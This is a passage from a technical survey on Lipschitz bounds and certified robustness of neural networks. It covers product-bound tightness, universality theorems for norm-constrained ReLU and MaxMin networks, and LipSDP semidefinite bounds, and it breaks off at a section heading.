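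The product bound is exact in ℓ2 at any depth when the weight matrices are square and orthogonal and the activations are absolute values, MaxMin or N-activations. Every layer's Jacobian is then orthogonal almost everywhere, so the network's Jacobian is too, and its Lipschitz constant equals the product bound of 1. Saturation alone does not make the bound tight, because weights can still cancel each other.

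For less ideal weights, Kuang and colleagues prove a guarantee for one hidden layer. Let f(x) = A|Wx|, where W is square and invertible. The Jacobian is ASW, where S is a diagonal matrix of signs. Every pattern of signs occurs for some x, because Wx can take any value. Averaging SWWᵀS over random signs cancels everything off the diagonal and leaves the diagonal of WWᵀ, whose entries are at least the square of the smallest singular value σ_min(W). At least one pattern must do as well as the average, so

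‖ASW‖₂ ≥ ‖A‖₂ σ_min(W) for some S.

The product bound is ‖A‖₂ times the largest singular value of W. It therefore overestimates the Lipschitz constant by at most a factor of W's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. For the cosine and sine pair, the factor is at most √2 times the condition number.

### Training the product bound to be tight

Kuang and colleagues cite earlier reports that the product bound is loose by factors ranging from 10² to more than 10²⁰. They accept that the bound is useless for arbitrary networks, but argue that training can produce networks for which it is good. They train with the ordinary classification loss plus λ times the product of the layer norms.

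Inactive units and biases can both make the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants a loose bound on the network's constant. For example, if y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), the product bound is a million, but z is always zero. For a sum of d ReLU units with alternating signs, the product bound in ℓ2 is d, but the true constant depends on the biases. It is 1 if the biases switch on positive and negative units in turn, and about d/2 if they switch on all the units of one sign before the others. A bound that ignores the biases gives the same value for both networks.

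The last cause is badly conditioned weights. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1/λ and its outgoing weights by λ leaves the function unchanged but can make the product bound arbitrarily large.

Kuang and colleagues recommend cosine and sine partly because trigonometric identities can absorb any bias into the next weight matrix, but terms can still cancel. For example, sin x + sin(x + π), which is always zero, becomes sin x − sin x, and its product bound is still 2. Their one-layer guarantee excludes such cases by requiring W to have full rank.

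Their main experiment uses MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. To check the bound K, they searched for pairs of inputs with the steepest change in output. The steepest slope found is a lower bound on the true constant, so K divided by that slope can overstate the looseness of K but never understate it. With cosine and sine activations and no penalty, K was 187 and the ratio 3.18. With the penalty at λ = 0.01, K fell to 5.69 and the ratio to 1.10, while test error fell from 1.70% to 1.41%. The search found a slope of 59 in the network without the penalty, so the penalty reduced the true constant at least tenfold, from at least 59 to at most 5.69.

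The same penalty worked with other activations. In the table, certified error is the share of test images that the network misclassified or failed to certify at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 in normalised pixel units. Attack error is the share it misclassified under an attack of that size.

| Activation | K | K / steepest slope found | Test accuracy | Attack error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
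| cos, sin | 5.66 | 1.10 | 98.60% | 4.9% | 31.3% |
| tanh, sech, log cosh | 5.24 | 1.10 | 98.73% | 4.4% | 23.0% |
| CReLU | 5.49 | 1.19 | 98.51% | 5.4% | 28.2% |
| Absolute value | 5.00 | 1.02 | 98.34% | 7.2% | 21.8% |
| ReLU | 6.37 | 1.08 | 98.25% | 8.0% | 46.1% |

The penalty, rather than saturation, accounts for most of the tightness. ReLU is not saturated, yet its bound was within 8% of the steepest slope found, a smaller gap than for three of the four saturated activations. Kuang and colleagues also attribute most of the effect in deeper networks to the penalty. Saturation seems to improve the trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the constant small. ReLU had the largest bound, the lowest accuracy and by far the highest certified error. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' observation that norm-constrained ReLU networks keep most of their units active, which preserves gradients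 but loses much of the networks' nonlinearity.

Of the five activations, the absolute value had the lowest certified error but a higher attack error than the other saturated activations. The certified errors may be somewhat too low, because Kuang and colleagues describe a test that compares the margin with the radius times K. A sound test in ℓ2 also needs a factor of √2, since two scores can change at once.

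The results are weaker outside ℓ2, as the same architecture shows when Kuang and colleagues penalise its ℓ1 or ℓ∞ bound instead.

| Norm and activation | K without penalty | Ratio | K with penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, cos and sin | 187 | 3.18 | 5.69 | 1.10 |
| ℓ1, absolute value | 1,405 | 65 | 8.35 | 2.22 |
| ℓ1, tanh x and x − tanh x | 3,810 | 151 | 8.02 | 2.18 |
| ℓ∞, absolute value | 20,649 | 83 | 152 | 3.39 |
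| ℓ∞, x and abs(x) | 35,988 | 120 | 150 | 3.30 |

In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, training removed most of the looseness but may have left a factor of two or three. The ℓ∞ certificates were still poor. At a radius of 1/32, the attack raised the absolute-value network's error to only 2.8%, but its certified error was 83%. This may be partly because the penalty was weaker, since Kuang and colleagues divided λ by the square root of the number of inputs (28 for MNIST) for ℓ∞. The gradients of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ losses took only a fifth to a quarter as long to compute as those of the ℓ2 loss.

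These experiments don't test the effect on bounds as loose as the most extreme ones reported, which are too large by a factor of about 10²⁰. With two hidden layers and no penalty, the ℓ2 bound was at most 3.18 times the true constant. The GloRo network from the first section is better evidence that the effect extends to larger models, since its product bound after training was only 1.44 times the lower estimate of its true constant.

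## What norm-constrained networks can and cannot approximate

In a norm-constrained network with 1-Lipschitz activations, every factor of the product bound is at most 1, so the network computes a 1-Lipschitz function. But such networks may not be able to approximate every 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily well. If they can't, certifying with layer norms excludes some robust classifiers, no matter how large the network is or how well it is trained.

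What a norm-constrained network can approximate depends on both the norm and the activation. In ℓ2, even ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, as Goujon (2026) proved in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*. In ℓ∞, no coordinatewise activation is enough to do this, but MaxMin is.

### The absolute value

The usual ReLU formula for the absolute value is |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). Its first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and its second is the row (1, 1). In ℓp, their norms are 2^(1/p) and 2^(1/q), where q is the dual exponent, so the product bound is 2 for every p. Rescaling the weights to meet the norm constraint gives |x|/2.

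No other choice of weights gives |x| exactly, even on a short interval around zero. Let v be the vector of derivatives of one layer's units with respect to x. At the input, v is the single number 1. A weight matrix with norm at most 1 cannot lengthen v, and ReLU sets the entries of inactive units to zero. For the output to have slope 1 or −1, v must keep length 1 through the whole network, so ReLU may never remove a nonzero entry. Every first-layer unit that depends on x must therefore be active at almost every x in the interval, which makes the first layer affine there. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the whole network is affine on the interval and cannot equal |x|, which is not affine there.

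This proof works for every finite p, because setting a nonzero entry to zero always shortens a vector in ℓp. In ℓ∞ the length may stay the same, but the argument still works when applied backwards through the gradients, which are measured in ℓ1. Anil and colleagues prove a more general version for ℓ2. If a norm-constrained network has coordinatewise, monotone, 1-Lipschitz activations and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, then the function it represents is linear.

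The argument so far applies only to slopes of exactly 1 in magnitude. It does not rule out a network with slopes of −0.99 and 0.99, which would stay within 0.01 of |x| on the interval from −1 to 1. Such networks exist in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞. Huster, Chiang and Chadha showed in 2018 that ReLU networks in ℓ∞ cannot even approximate |x|, as Anil and colleagues report.

The size of the unavoidable error in ℓ∞ follows from a short calculation. For any unit h, let a = h(1) − h(0) and b = h(−1) − h(0), and define

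N(a, b) = max(|a|, |b|, |a + b|).

For the input, a = 1 and b = −1, so N = 1. An increasing 1-Lipschitz activation multiplies a and b by factors between 0 and 1, which cannot increase N. Since N is a norm, a weighted sum of units whose absolute weights add up to at most 1 cannot exceed the largest N among those units. The output therefore satisfies |a + b| ≤ 1, while |x| has a + b = 2. If the network is within ε of |x| at the points −1, 0 and 1, then 2 − 4ε ≤ 1, so ε is at least 1/4. A single hidden layer can compute |x|/2 + 1/4, which attains this error, so deeper ReLU networks cannot do better. The same bound holds in ℓ1, where the argument uses the sum of N over a layer's units instead of the maximum.

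### MaxMin and the lattice argument

Anil and colleagues obtained the first universality theorem for norm-constrained networks by using lattices, which are sets of functions that contain max(f, g) and min(f, g) whenever they contain f and g. Let L be a lattice of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded set. Suppose that, for any two points x and y in the set and any values a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, some function in L takes the value a at x and b at y. Their lemma states that L then contains functions arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz function on the set.

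The proof approximates a target f by combining functions that each match f at two points. For a fixed x and each y, L contains a function that agrees with f at x and y. This function is above f − ε in a neighbourhood of y. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the set, and the maximum of the corresponding functions is above f − ε everywhere and still equals f at x. This maximum is also below f + ε in a neighbourhood of x. As x varies, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the set, and the minimum of the corresponding maxima is within ε of f everywhere.

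MaxMin networks form such a lattice under a mixed constraint. The first weight matrix must have p→∞ norm at most 1, every later matrix must have ∞-norm at most 1, and the output is a single number. Stacking the first matrices of two networks f and g and arranging the later ones as diagonal blocks gives a network that outputs both f and g. Neither step increases the norms, because both norms depend only on the largest row. A final MaxMin then produces max(f, g) and min(f, g), and the row (1, 0) or (0, 1) selects one of them.

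The mixed constraint covers every ℓp input norm, including ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The exponent p matters only when a function has to match given values at two points x and y, which a single affine function w · z + c can do. By Hölder's inequality, some w with dual norm 1 satisfies w · (x − y) = ‖x − y‖p, and scaling w down gives any smaller difference. The theorem therefore includes ℓ2 inputs, although Brau and colleagues describe it as a result in ℓ∞ geometry whose transfer to ℓ2 is not immediate. Their description is correct for networks with a spectral-norm constraint on every layer.

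Both norms in the mixed constraint can be computed exactly from the rows of a matrix, so the hardness of computing p→p norms does not prevent universal certification in any ℓp. For vector outputs measured in ℓ∞, one can run a separate network for each coordinate, since a map into ℓ∞ is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each coordinate is. Anil and colleagues note this for ℓ∞ inputs, and the same reasoning applies to the other input norms.

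For example, suppose points of different classes in a finite dataset are at least 2r apart in ℓp, and the score of each class is minus the ℓp distance from the input to the nearest data point of that class. Every score is 1-Lipschitz and every data point has a margin of at least 2r, which gives a certified radius of r when the scores are measured in ℓ∞. A large enough MaxMin network can approximate these scores and certify every data point at a radius as close to r as desired.

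The lattice proof fails for spectral norms because vertically stacking two copies of a matrix with norm 1 gives a matrix with norm √2. In practice, Anil and colleagues found no 1-Lipschitz function that GroupSort networks with spectral norms of at most 1 failed to approximate, but they left open whether these networks can approximate all such functions.

### Order statistics in ℓ∞

The |x| argument depends on monotone activations, so a non-monotone activation might avoid this limit. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions Using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon, Bohra and Unser, 2023) studies learned splines. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), the spline paper shows that splines with three linear pieces are as expressive as any coordinatewise 1-Lipschitz activation, and that networks using them can approximate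 every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable. The spline paper leaves functions of several variables open.

For ℓ∞, Zhang and colleagues proved that the answer is negative. Their counterexamples are the order statistics, which return the k-th largest coordinate of a vector and are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. Take the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1, and compare its value at the origin with its value at each basis vector eᵢ, which has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For a first-layer unit h(x) = σ(w · x + c),

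|h(e₁) − h(0)| + … + |h(e_d) − h(0)| ≤ |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1.

A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of such units with absolute weights adding up to at most 1, so its total change over the d pairs is also at most 1. The bound passes through every layer to the output f. For at least one i, then, f(eᵢ) and f(0) differ by at most 1/d, while the true maximum changes from 0 to 1. The errors at these two points add up to at least 1 − 1/d, so one of them is at least

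1/2 − 1/(2d).

For d = 2 the unavoidable error is 1/4, and for a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3072, it is 0.4998. The constant function 1/2, which ignores the input, has an error of 0.5, so at that dimension the best network is barely better. The bound does not depend on width or depth, and it holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation of one variable, even if each unit uses a different one. Zhang and colleagues also show that a linear function attains the bound.

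The proof for the other order statistics uses Boolean functions, which take inputs of zeros and ones and return 0 or 1. On such inputs, the k-th largest coordinate is 1 exactly when at least k coordinates are 1. Zhang and colleagues pair every input that has k ones with each input obtained by changing a single 1 to 0. By symmetry, each of the d coordinates changes in 1/d of the pairs, so the average change in the network's output is again at most 1/d.

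Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about certificates for any non-constant Boolean function that depends only on the number of ones in its input, such as AND, OR or majority. For OR, the dataset needs only d + 1 points: the origin in one class and the basis vectors in the other. All the points are at ℓ∞ distance 1 from each other, so the nearest-neighbour scores certify a radius of 1/2. No network with coordinatewise activations and ∞-norms of at most 1 can certify all the points at a radius above 1/(2d), which is about 0.0006 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. They suggest that this limit helps explain poor results on MNIST, whose pixels are almost all black or white, though real digits are less adversarially arranged than basis vectors.

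The same calculation shows how loose the product bound has to be if one drops the constraint. If the ∞-norms of the layers multiply to K, the error is at least (1 − K/d)/2, so an exact maximum requires K ≥ d. When d is a power of two, K = d is also enough. The formula

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

uses a first matrix with ∞-norm 1 and a second with ∞-norm 2, and log₂ d rounds of pairwise maxima give a product of d. In ℓ∞, the product bound for this network is therefore d times the true Lipschitz constant, and no network with coordinatewise activations can do better. In ℓ2 the same formula costs nothing, because absolute values can replace MaxMin there without increasing the product bound.

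Zhang and colleagues conclude that preserving gradients is not sufficient for expressiveness. The absolute value preserves every gradient's length, yet in ℓ∞ it fails as badly as ReLU on the maximum of many inputs. MaxMin escapes because each of its outputs depends on two weighted sums instead of one. The total change over the pairs can then double at each activation, so for a MaxMin network with M layers the lower bound becomes

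1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d.

This is at least 1/4 when M is at most log₂ d. A MaxMin network of any width therefore needs at least 12 layers to approximate the maximum of 3072 inputs with an error below 1/4. A depth proportional to log d is enough to compute any order statistic exactly, but some Boolean functions of d variables require a depth proportional to d. Without norm constraints, ReLU networks of depth about log₂(d + 1) can represent every piecewise linear function of d variables, according to *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020). The classical universal approximation theorem needs only two layers. No comparable fixed-depth theorem was known for Lipschitz networks, according to *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019). For MaxMin networks in ℓ∞, the results of Zhang and colleagues rule out any depth that doesn't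 grow with d.

Networks designed for the ℓ∞ norm, including SortNet and ℓ∞-distance networks, avoid the problem by building order statistics into each unit.

### ReLU networks are universal in ℓ2

Goujon proved that ReLU networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz map from ℝ^d to ℝ^m to within any ε > 0 on any closed and bounded set. Distances are Euclidean in both the input and output spaces. Goujon developed the proof with help from a large language model, and Lean has checked it. A month earlier, Brau and colleagues had described the case of vector outputs as unknown.

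The absolute value shows how depth gets around the obstacle. Each input x starts at the point (x, 0) in the plane, and the aim is to fold this horizontal line into a vertical ray, with x at height |x|. A norm-constrained ReLU network cannot do this exactly, but it can bend the line into a V and then narrow the V a little at a time. Each arm turns by θ = π/(2J) at each step, so J turns make a right angle. To turn the right arm, the network projects it onto the half-plane above the line through the origin at the next angle. This moves every point below that line to the nearest point on it and leaves the left arm unchanged. A second projection turns the left arm in the same way.

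Each projection takes one hidden layer. The network rotates the plane so that the edge of the half-plane is horizontal, applies ReLU to the vertical coordinate, and rotates back. It preserves the other coordinate t by computing relu(t + B) − B with a large enough B. All the rotations have spectral norm 1. Projecting onto a line at angle θ multiplies a point's distance from the origin by cos θ, so after J turns the height is

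cos(π/(2J))^J · |x|.

The last turn only requires reading off the height, so the construction uses 2(J − 1) hidden layers.

| Turns J | Hidden layers | Slope reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.729 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.883 |
| 100 | 198 | 0.988 |

The missing slope is at most π²/(8J), or about 1.23/J, so it goes to zero as the depth grows but never reaches it.

For a general f, Goujon first reduces the problem to finitely many sample points xᵢ with values yᵢ = f(xᵢ). If the samples are dense enough and the network is nearly correct on them, it is nearly correct everywhere, because the network and f are both 1-Lipschitz. The network then moves each sample from (xᵢ, 0) to a multiple of (0, yᵢ). After k of the J steps, sample i is at

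(a_k xᵢ, b_k yᵢ), where (a_k, b_k) = cos(θ)^k · (cos kθ, sin kθ).

Each step is a proximal map. For a convex function φ, this map sends a point v to the point u that minimises φ(u) + ½‖u − v‖₂². Proximal maps are more restricted than 1-Lipschitz maps. If Δ is the difference between two points before the step and Δ′ the difference afterwards, then

‖Δ′‖₂² ≤ ⟨Δ′, Δ⟩.

Moving the samples directly from (xᵢ, 0) to (0, yᵢ) violates this inequality, because Δ and Δ′ would be perpendicular. If a step turns Δ by an angle θ and multiplies its length by s, the inequality becomes s² ≤ s cos θ, so s ≤ cos θ. The same factor therefore applies to every f that preserves distances, and the total factor over J steps is again cos(π/(2J))^J.

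Goujon chooses φ as the maximum of affine functions, one per sample, whose slope is the sample's old position minus its new one. The proximal map moves sample i correctly if its own affine function is the largest at its new position. With suitable constants, its lead over the affine function of sample j at step k is

½ a_k (a_(k−1) − a_k) (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂² − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖₂²).

This is never negative, because a_k decreases and f is 1-Lipschitz.

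The remaining task is to compute the proximal maps with ReLU. Goujon approximates each one by a projection onto the region above the graph of a small multiple of φ. This region is an intersection of half-spaces. If T projects onto these half-spaces one after another, repeating

F(x) ← αx + (1 − α)T(F(x))

with a small α brings F(x) close to the projection onto the intersection. The weighted average also respects the norm constraint. The network makes two copies of its input, scaled by √α and √(1 − α), processes them in parallel, and recombines them with the same two weights. Every block is 1-Lipschitz, so later blocks do not amplify the errors of earlier ones.

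The construction has no direct equivalent in ℓp norms other than ℓ2, because its half-space projections need rotations. A half-space can face in any direction, and aligning it with a coordinate axis takes a general rotation, which is an isometry only in ℓ2. The weighted averages do satisfy the norm constraint in every ℓp if p-th and q-th roots replace the square roots. In ℓ∞, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues rules out any substitute for the construction with coordinatewise activations. In ℓ1, the bound on |x| rules out a substitute with monotone activations. For other values of p, neither Goujon's proof nor these counterexamples show whether such a substitute exists.

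For certification in ℓ2, the theorem means that constraining the layer norms causes no loss in principle. If a network is within ε of a 1-Lipschitz score function F, each margin is at most √2 · ε smaller than under F, and each certified radius is at most ε smaller.

### What other networks inherit

MaxMin networks with spectral norms of at most 1 are universal too, because

MaxMin(x, 0) = (relu(x), min(x, 0)).

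A ReLU network can be converted to a MaxMin network by pairing each hidden unit with a constant zero and giving the second output of each pair zero weight in the next layer. This doubles the width of the hidden layers but changes neither the depth nor the spectral norms. The conversion answers the question that Anil and colleagues left open and also covers vector outputs. Absolute-value networks are also universal in ℓ2, because a MaxMin layer is an absolute-value layer between two orthogonal matrices. Learned splines with slopes between −1 and 1 are universal in ℓ2 too, since ReLU is one of them, but for functions of several variables they are not universal in ℓ∞.

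Requiring orthogonal weights does not weaken the result either, because any matrix W with spectral norm at most 1 is a block of a larger orthogonal matrix. A network can start with extra coordinates set to zero, use the larger matrices in its hidden layers, carry the unwanted outputs along unchanged, and discard them at the end.

Before Goujon's theorem, changing the architecture seemed to be the way to make ReLU universal. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. A residual layer adds a correction to its input, which helps because the layer can then, for example, compute −|x| exactly as x − 2 relu(x). For an extended version of their networks, a width of d + 3 is enough for d inputs, so only the depth has to grow.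 Goujon's theorem needs no residual connections and allows vector outputs, but it gives no bound on width or depth.

The lack of a limit on size matters in practice. Anil and colleagues trained networks with 2-norm constraints to approximate high-dimensional cones with slope 1, using an objective whose best possible value is 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
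|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ReLU networks improved only slightly with depth. By Goujon's theorem, ReLU networks can score arbitrarily close to 1, but they may need far more than seven layers, and training may not find them. In another experiment, Anil and colleagues trained networks on MNIST under a Lipschitz bound of 10. The GroupSort networks nearly reached the bound on the training data, while the ReLU networks reached only about 8.

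### Corners and tight ℓ2 certificates

Even a network with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 can give loose certificates if its decision boundary has corners. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) compares the points at Euclidean distance ε from the decision boundary with the points that a Lipschitz bound can just certify at radius ε. Around a corner, the points at distance ε form a circular arc, while the just-certifiable points form a level curve of the margin, which consists of straight pieces if the network is piecewise linear. These curves cannot coincide, so no finite ReLU or MaxMin network with such a corner certifies exactly the right points.

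Leino's example is a classifier with scores 0 and max(x₁, x₂). A MaxMin network with two hidden units can compute these scores. The score difference has Lipschitz constant 1, and the product bound is exact. The point (0.8, 0.8) is 1.13 from the nearest point of the boundary, the corner at the origin, but its certified radius is only 0.8. With d inputs, the certificate can be too small by a factor of √d.

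Leino also compares volumes near a corner where d perpendicular half-spaces meet. In a cube of side ε opposite the corner, this network certifies no interior point at radius ε, although only the points within ε of the corner are unsafe. Those unsafe points fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions but 0.25% in ten.

These mismatches occur only in norms with curved unit balls. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the distance to a piecewise linear boundary is also piecewise linear. In Leino's example, the ℓ∞ distance from (0.8, 0.8) to the boundary is 0.8, which equals the certified radius.

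If any Lipschitz function is allowed, the problem disappears in ℓ2 as well. Leino proves that every decision boundary of a Lipschitz classifier can be implemented so that the Lipschitz certificate is exact, using scores based on the distance to the boundary. A piecewise linear network can approximate these scores by rounding off the level curves with many short segments. On a synthetic dataset with one right-angled corner, a network with 20 hidden units certified more points than the two-unit network, but nearly perfect certification required 200 hidden units.

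Goujon's theorem does not contradict Leino's incompleteness result, which concerns exact certification by a finite network. It shows that a network can round off the corners without loosening the product bound. Leino relied on the classical approximation theorem, which allows arbitrarily large weights. Under Goujon's theorem, a ReLU network with layer norms of at most 1 can approximate the signed distance to the boundary within any η > 0. The network then certifies each point at a radius within η of its true distance, although its decision boundary may shift by up to η. For scalar scores, MaxMin networks with the mixed constraint were already known to have this property.

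The theorem gives no reason to expect that the number of extra units is small. It also does not address Leino's concern about generalisation, which is that training rewards a network for rounding its level curves near training points, but a test point may lie near a different corner. Leino therefore recommends smooth activations that also preserve gradients.

### How large the networks have to be

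Approximation rates describe how quickly the error falls as a network grows. They usually concern functions with smoothness s, which roughly means bounded derivatives up to order s. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results for ReLU networks under norm constraints. Jiao, Wang and Yang showed in 2023 that the error can fall as D^(−s/d) if the product of the layers' ∞-norms grows as D^((d+1)/d). Their upper bound does not decrease with depth when the product is fixed. For networks with one hidden layer, Yang and Zhou proved that a fixed bound on the norm is enough when s > (d + 3)/2, and that the error is then roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the width when d is large.

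Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, extend the ∞-norm results to other activations, starting with those whose slopes lie between 0 and 1. They also prove lower bounds on the error, based on how well the networks can fit random labels of ±1 at n points. For inputs between −B and B, depth L and a norm product of K, the average fit is at most

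BK √(2(L + 1 + log d)) / √n.

This formula does not depend on width, so widening a network cannot make up for a tight norm bound. Adding depth helps, but only slowly.

Shi and colleagues obtain a better result for ℓ2 by changing the product bound. Two ReLU units with exactly opposite weights and biases can never be active together, so their split spectral norm product includes at most one unit from each such pair in a layer's norm. For relu(x) + relu(−x), the ordinary product bound is 2, but the split product is 1, the true Lipschitz constant of |x|. The split product is a sound upper bound for every network, but it improves on the ordinary one only if the weights contain exact opposites, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce.

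Shi and colleagues use this bound to prove that ReLU networks can approximate every function with smoothness s > d/2 + 1 to an error of order D^(−s/d) at depth of order D log D. The width and the split product stay fixed as D grows. The proof uses a new way to compute x². The standard construction composes steep sawtooth functions, and its norm product grows exponentially with the accuracy. The new construction rescales the sawteeth so that each has slope 1, which gives an error of 2^(−D) at depth D with a fixed split product of about 2.3.

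Although the norm budget is fixed, the proof allows it to be enormous. For one part of the construction, the explicit bound on the split product is about 138 for one input but exceeds e raised to the power of a trillion for two. A certificate that divided the margin by such a number would be useless. The smoothness condition is also strict, requiring more than 1,500 derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image. The distance functions that give ideal certificates usually have kinks, so they don't satisfy it. Goujon's theorem covers them with a product bound of 1, but it doesn't give a rate.

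## Semidefinite bounds and the activation functions they admit

The product bound uses only the norm of each weight matrix and the steepest slope of each activation. A semidefinite program can use more of the network's structure and so prove a smaller ℓ2 Lipschitz constant for the same weights. Such a program is a convex optimisation problem whose constraint has the form M ⪯ 0, meaning that zᵀMz ≤ 0 for every vector z. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard version, LipSDP.

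For ReLU networks, the improvement comes from the fact that a unit's output never falls when its input rises, and rises by at most the same amount. If the inputs of two units both rise, their outputs therefore cannot move in opposite directions, a case the product bound allows.

### The matrix inequality

A one-variable function σ is slope-restricted on [α, β] if the line through any two points of its graph has a slope between α and β. For ReLU the interval is [0, 1]. If an input change a causes an output change c, then

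(c − αa)(c − βa) ≤ 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues call this an incremental quadratic constraint. For ReLU it reads c(a − c) ≥ 0.

Now take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Vσ(Ux + b). Let δ be a change in the input and h the resulting change in the hidden outputs. Multiplying the constraint of each unit i by −2tᵢ, for any tᵢ ≥ 0, and adding up gives

−2αβ δᵀUᵀTUδ + 2(α + β) δᵀUᵀTh − 2hᵀTh ≥ 0,

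where T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers tᵢ. The goal is to prove that ‖Vh‖₂² ≤ ρ‖δ‖₂². This follows if ‖Vh‖₂² − ρ‖δ‖₂² plus the left-hand side above is never positive, which is the matrix inequality

```
M(ρ, T) =  [ −2αβ UᵀTU − ρI    (α + β) UᵀT ]
           [ (α + β) TU        −2T + VᵀV   ]   ⪯ 0.
```

If ρ and T satisfy M ⪯ 0, then f has Lipschitz constant at most √ρ in ℓ2. LipSDP looks for the smallest such ρ, and a solver can find the global minimum because M depends linearly on ρ and T. The bound can be certified without trusting the solver by checking that M ⪯ 0 for the values it returns. Deeper networks have a larger matrix with a block for each layer.

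### Two neurons

The function f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is constant elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Here U is the column (1, 1) and V is the row (1, −1). Both have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. With T = I and ρ = 1, the matrix is

```
M =  [ −1   1   1 ]
     [  1  −1  −1 ]
     [  1  −1  −1 ]
```

This matrix equals −vvᵀ for v = (1, −1, −1), so zᵀMz = −⟨v, z⟩² ≤ 0 for every z. LipSDP therefore certifies the exact Lipschitz constant, 1.

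For activations with slopes in [0, 1], LipSDP's bound is never looser than the product bound, because T = ‖V‖₂² · I always satisfies the inequality with √ρ = ‖U‖₂‖V‖₂. The two bounds can be equal, however. Both give 2 for relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x and so has Lipschitz constant 1. The biases do not appear in M, so LipSDP's bound must hold for every choice of biases, including those in relu(x + 5) − relu(5 − x), which has slope 2 near zero. The split norm product from the previous section takes biases into account and gives 1 for the original function.

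In their experiments, Fazlyab and colleagues compare LipSDP's bound with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. They treat this norm as a lower bound on the true constant, but it can be larger. For relu(x) − relu(−x), the norm is 2 and the true constant is 1. When LipSDP's bound is close to the norm, as on their MNIST networks, it is nearly the best possible without using the biases, but the true constant may still be smaller.

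### A correction to the multipliers

The original LipSDP allowed T to be non-diagonal. For any two units i and j with the same activation function, it could add a non-negative multiple of (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ to a diagonal matrix, where eᵢ is the i-th basis vector. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* notes that the lemma behind this is incorrect and that T must be diagonal.

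The original version fails on the two-neuron network. It allows T = ½ · [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], which gives TU = 0 and −2T + VᵀV = 0, so M ⪯ 0 for every positive ρ. That would prove that f is constant, but f rises from 0 to 1.

The mistake was to apply the slope restriction to the difference between two units' changes. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −2 to 0. The inputs change by 1 and 2, and the outputs change by 1 and 0. The difference between the input changes is −1 and the difference between the output changes is 1, so the ratio is −1, which is outside [0, 1].

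The correction rules out LipSDP-Network, which couples pairs of units and which Fazlyab and colleagues described as the most accurate of the three published variants. The other two, LipSDP-Neuron (one multiplier per unit) and LipSDP-Layer (one per layer), are sound.

### Which coordinatewise activations fit

For the network σ(x) − σ(x − 1), one can solve the program by hand for any interval [α, β], and the bound is β − α. The table compares this bound with the product bound and the true constant.

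| Activation σ | [α, β] | Product bound | LipSDP | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | [0, 1] | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 for negative inputs | [0.1, 1] | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| tanh | [0, 1] | 2 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Sigmoid | [0, 0.25] | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| GELU | [−0.129, 1.129] | 2.258 | 1.258 | 0.73 |
| SiLU | [−0.1, 1.1] | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Absolute value | [−1, 1] | 2 | 2 | 2 |

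Tanh and the sigmoid fit at once, although Fazlyab and colleagues give the sigmoid a needlessly wide interval, [0, 1].

GELU and SiLU do not meet the original definition's requirement that α ≥ 0, because both decrease over part of their domain. This contradicts the statement by Fazlyab and colleagues that every activation used in deep learning meets it. For both functions, the slopes at x and −x sum to 1, so GELU's largest slope of 1.129 implies a smallest slope of −0.129. LipSDP still works because the derivation of the matrix inequality doesn't use the sign of α. However, −2αβ UᵀTU becomes a positive term, which ρ has to offset. In the two-neuron network, this raises the bound by 26% for GELU and 20% for SiLU compared with ReLU. The increase is unavoidable without using the biases, since GELU(x) − GELU(x − 2√2) has slope 1.258 at x = √2.

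A narrower interval never gives a larger bound for the same weights, but training with a different activation function may produce different weights. Fazlyab and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained with leaky ReLU had larger Lipschitz bounds than ReLU networks of the same shape.

### GroupSort and Householder

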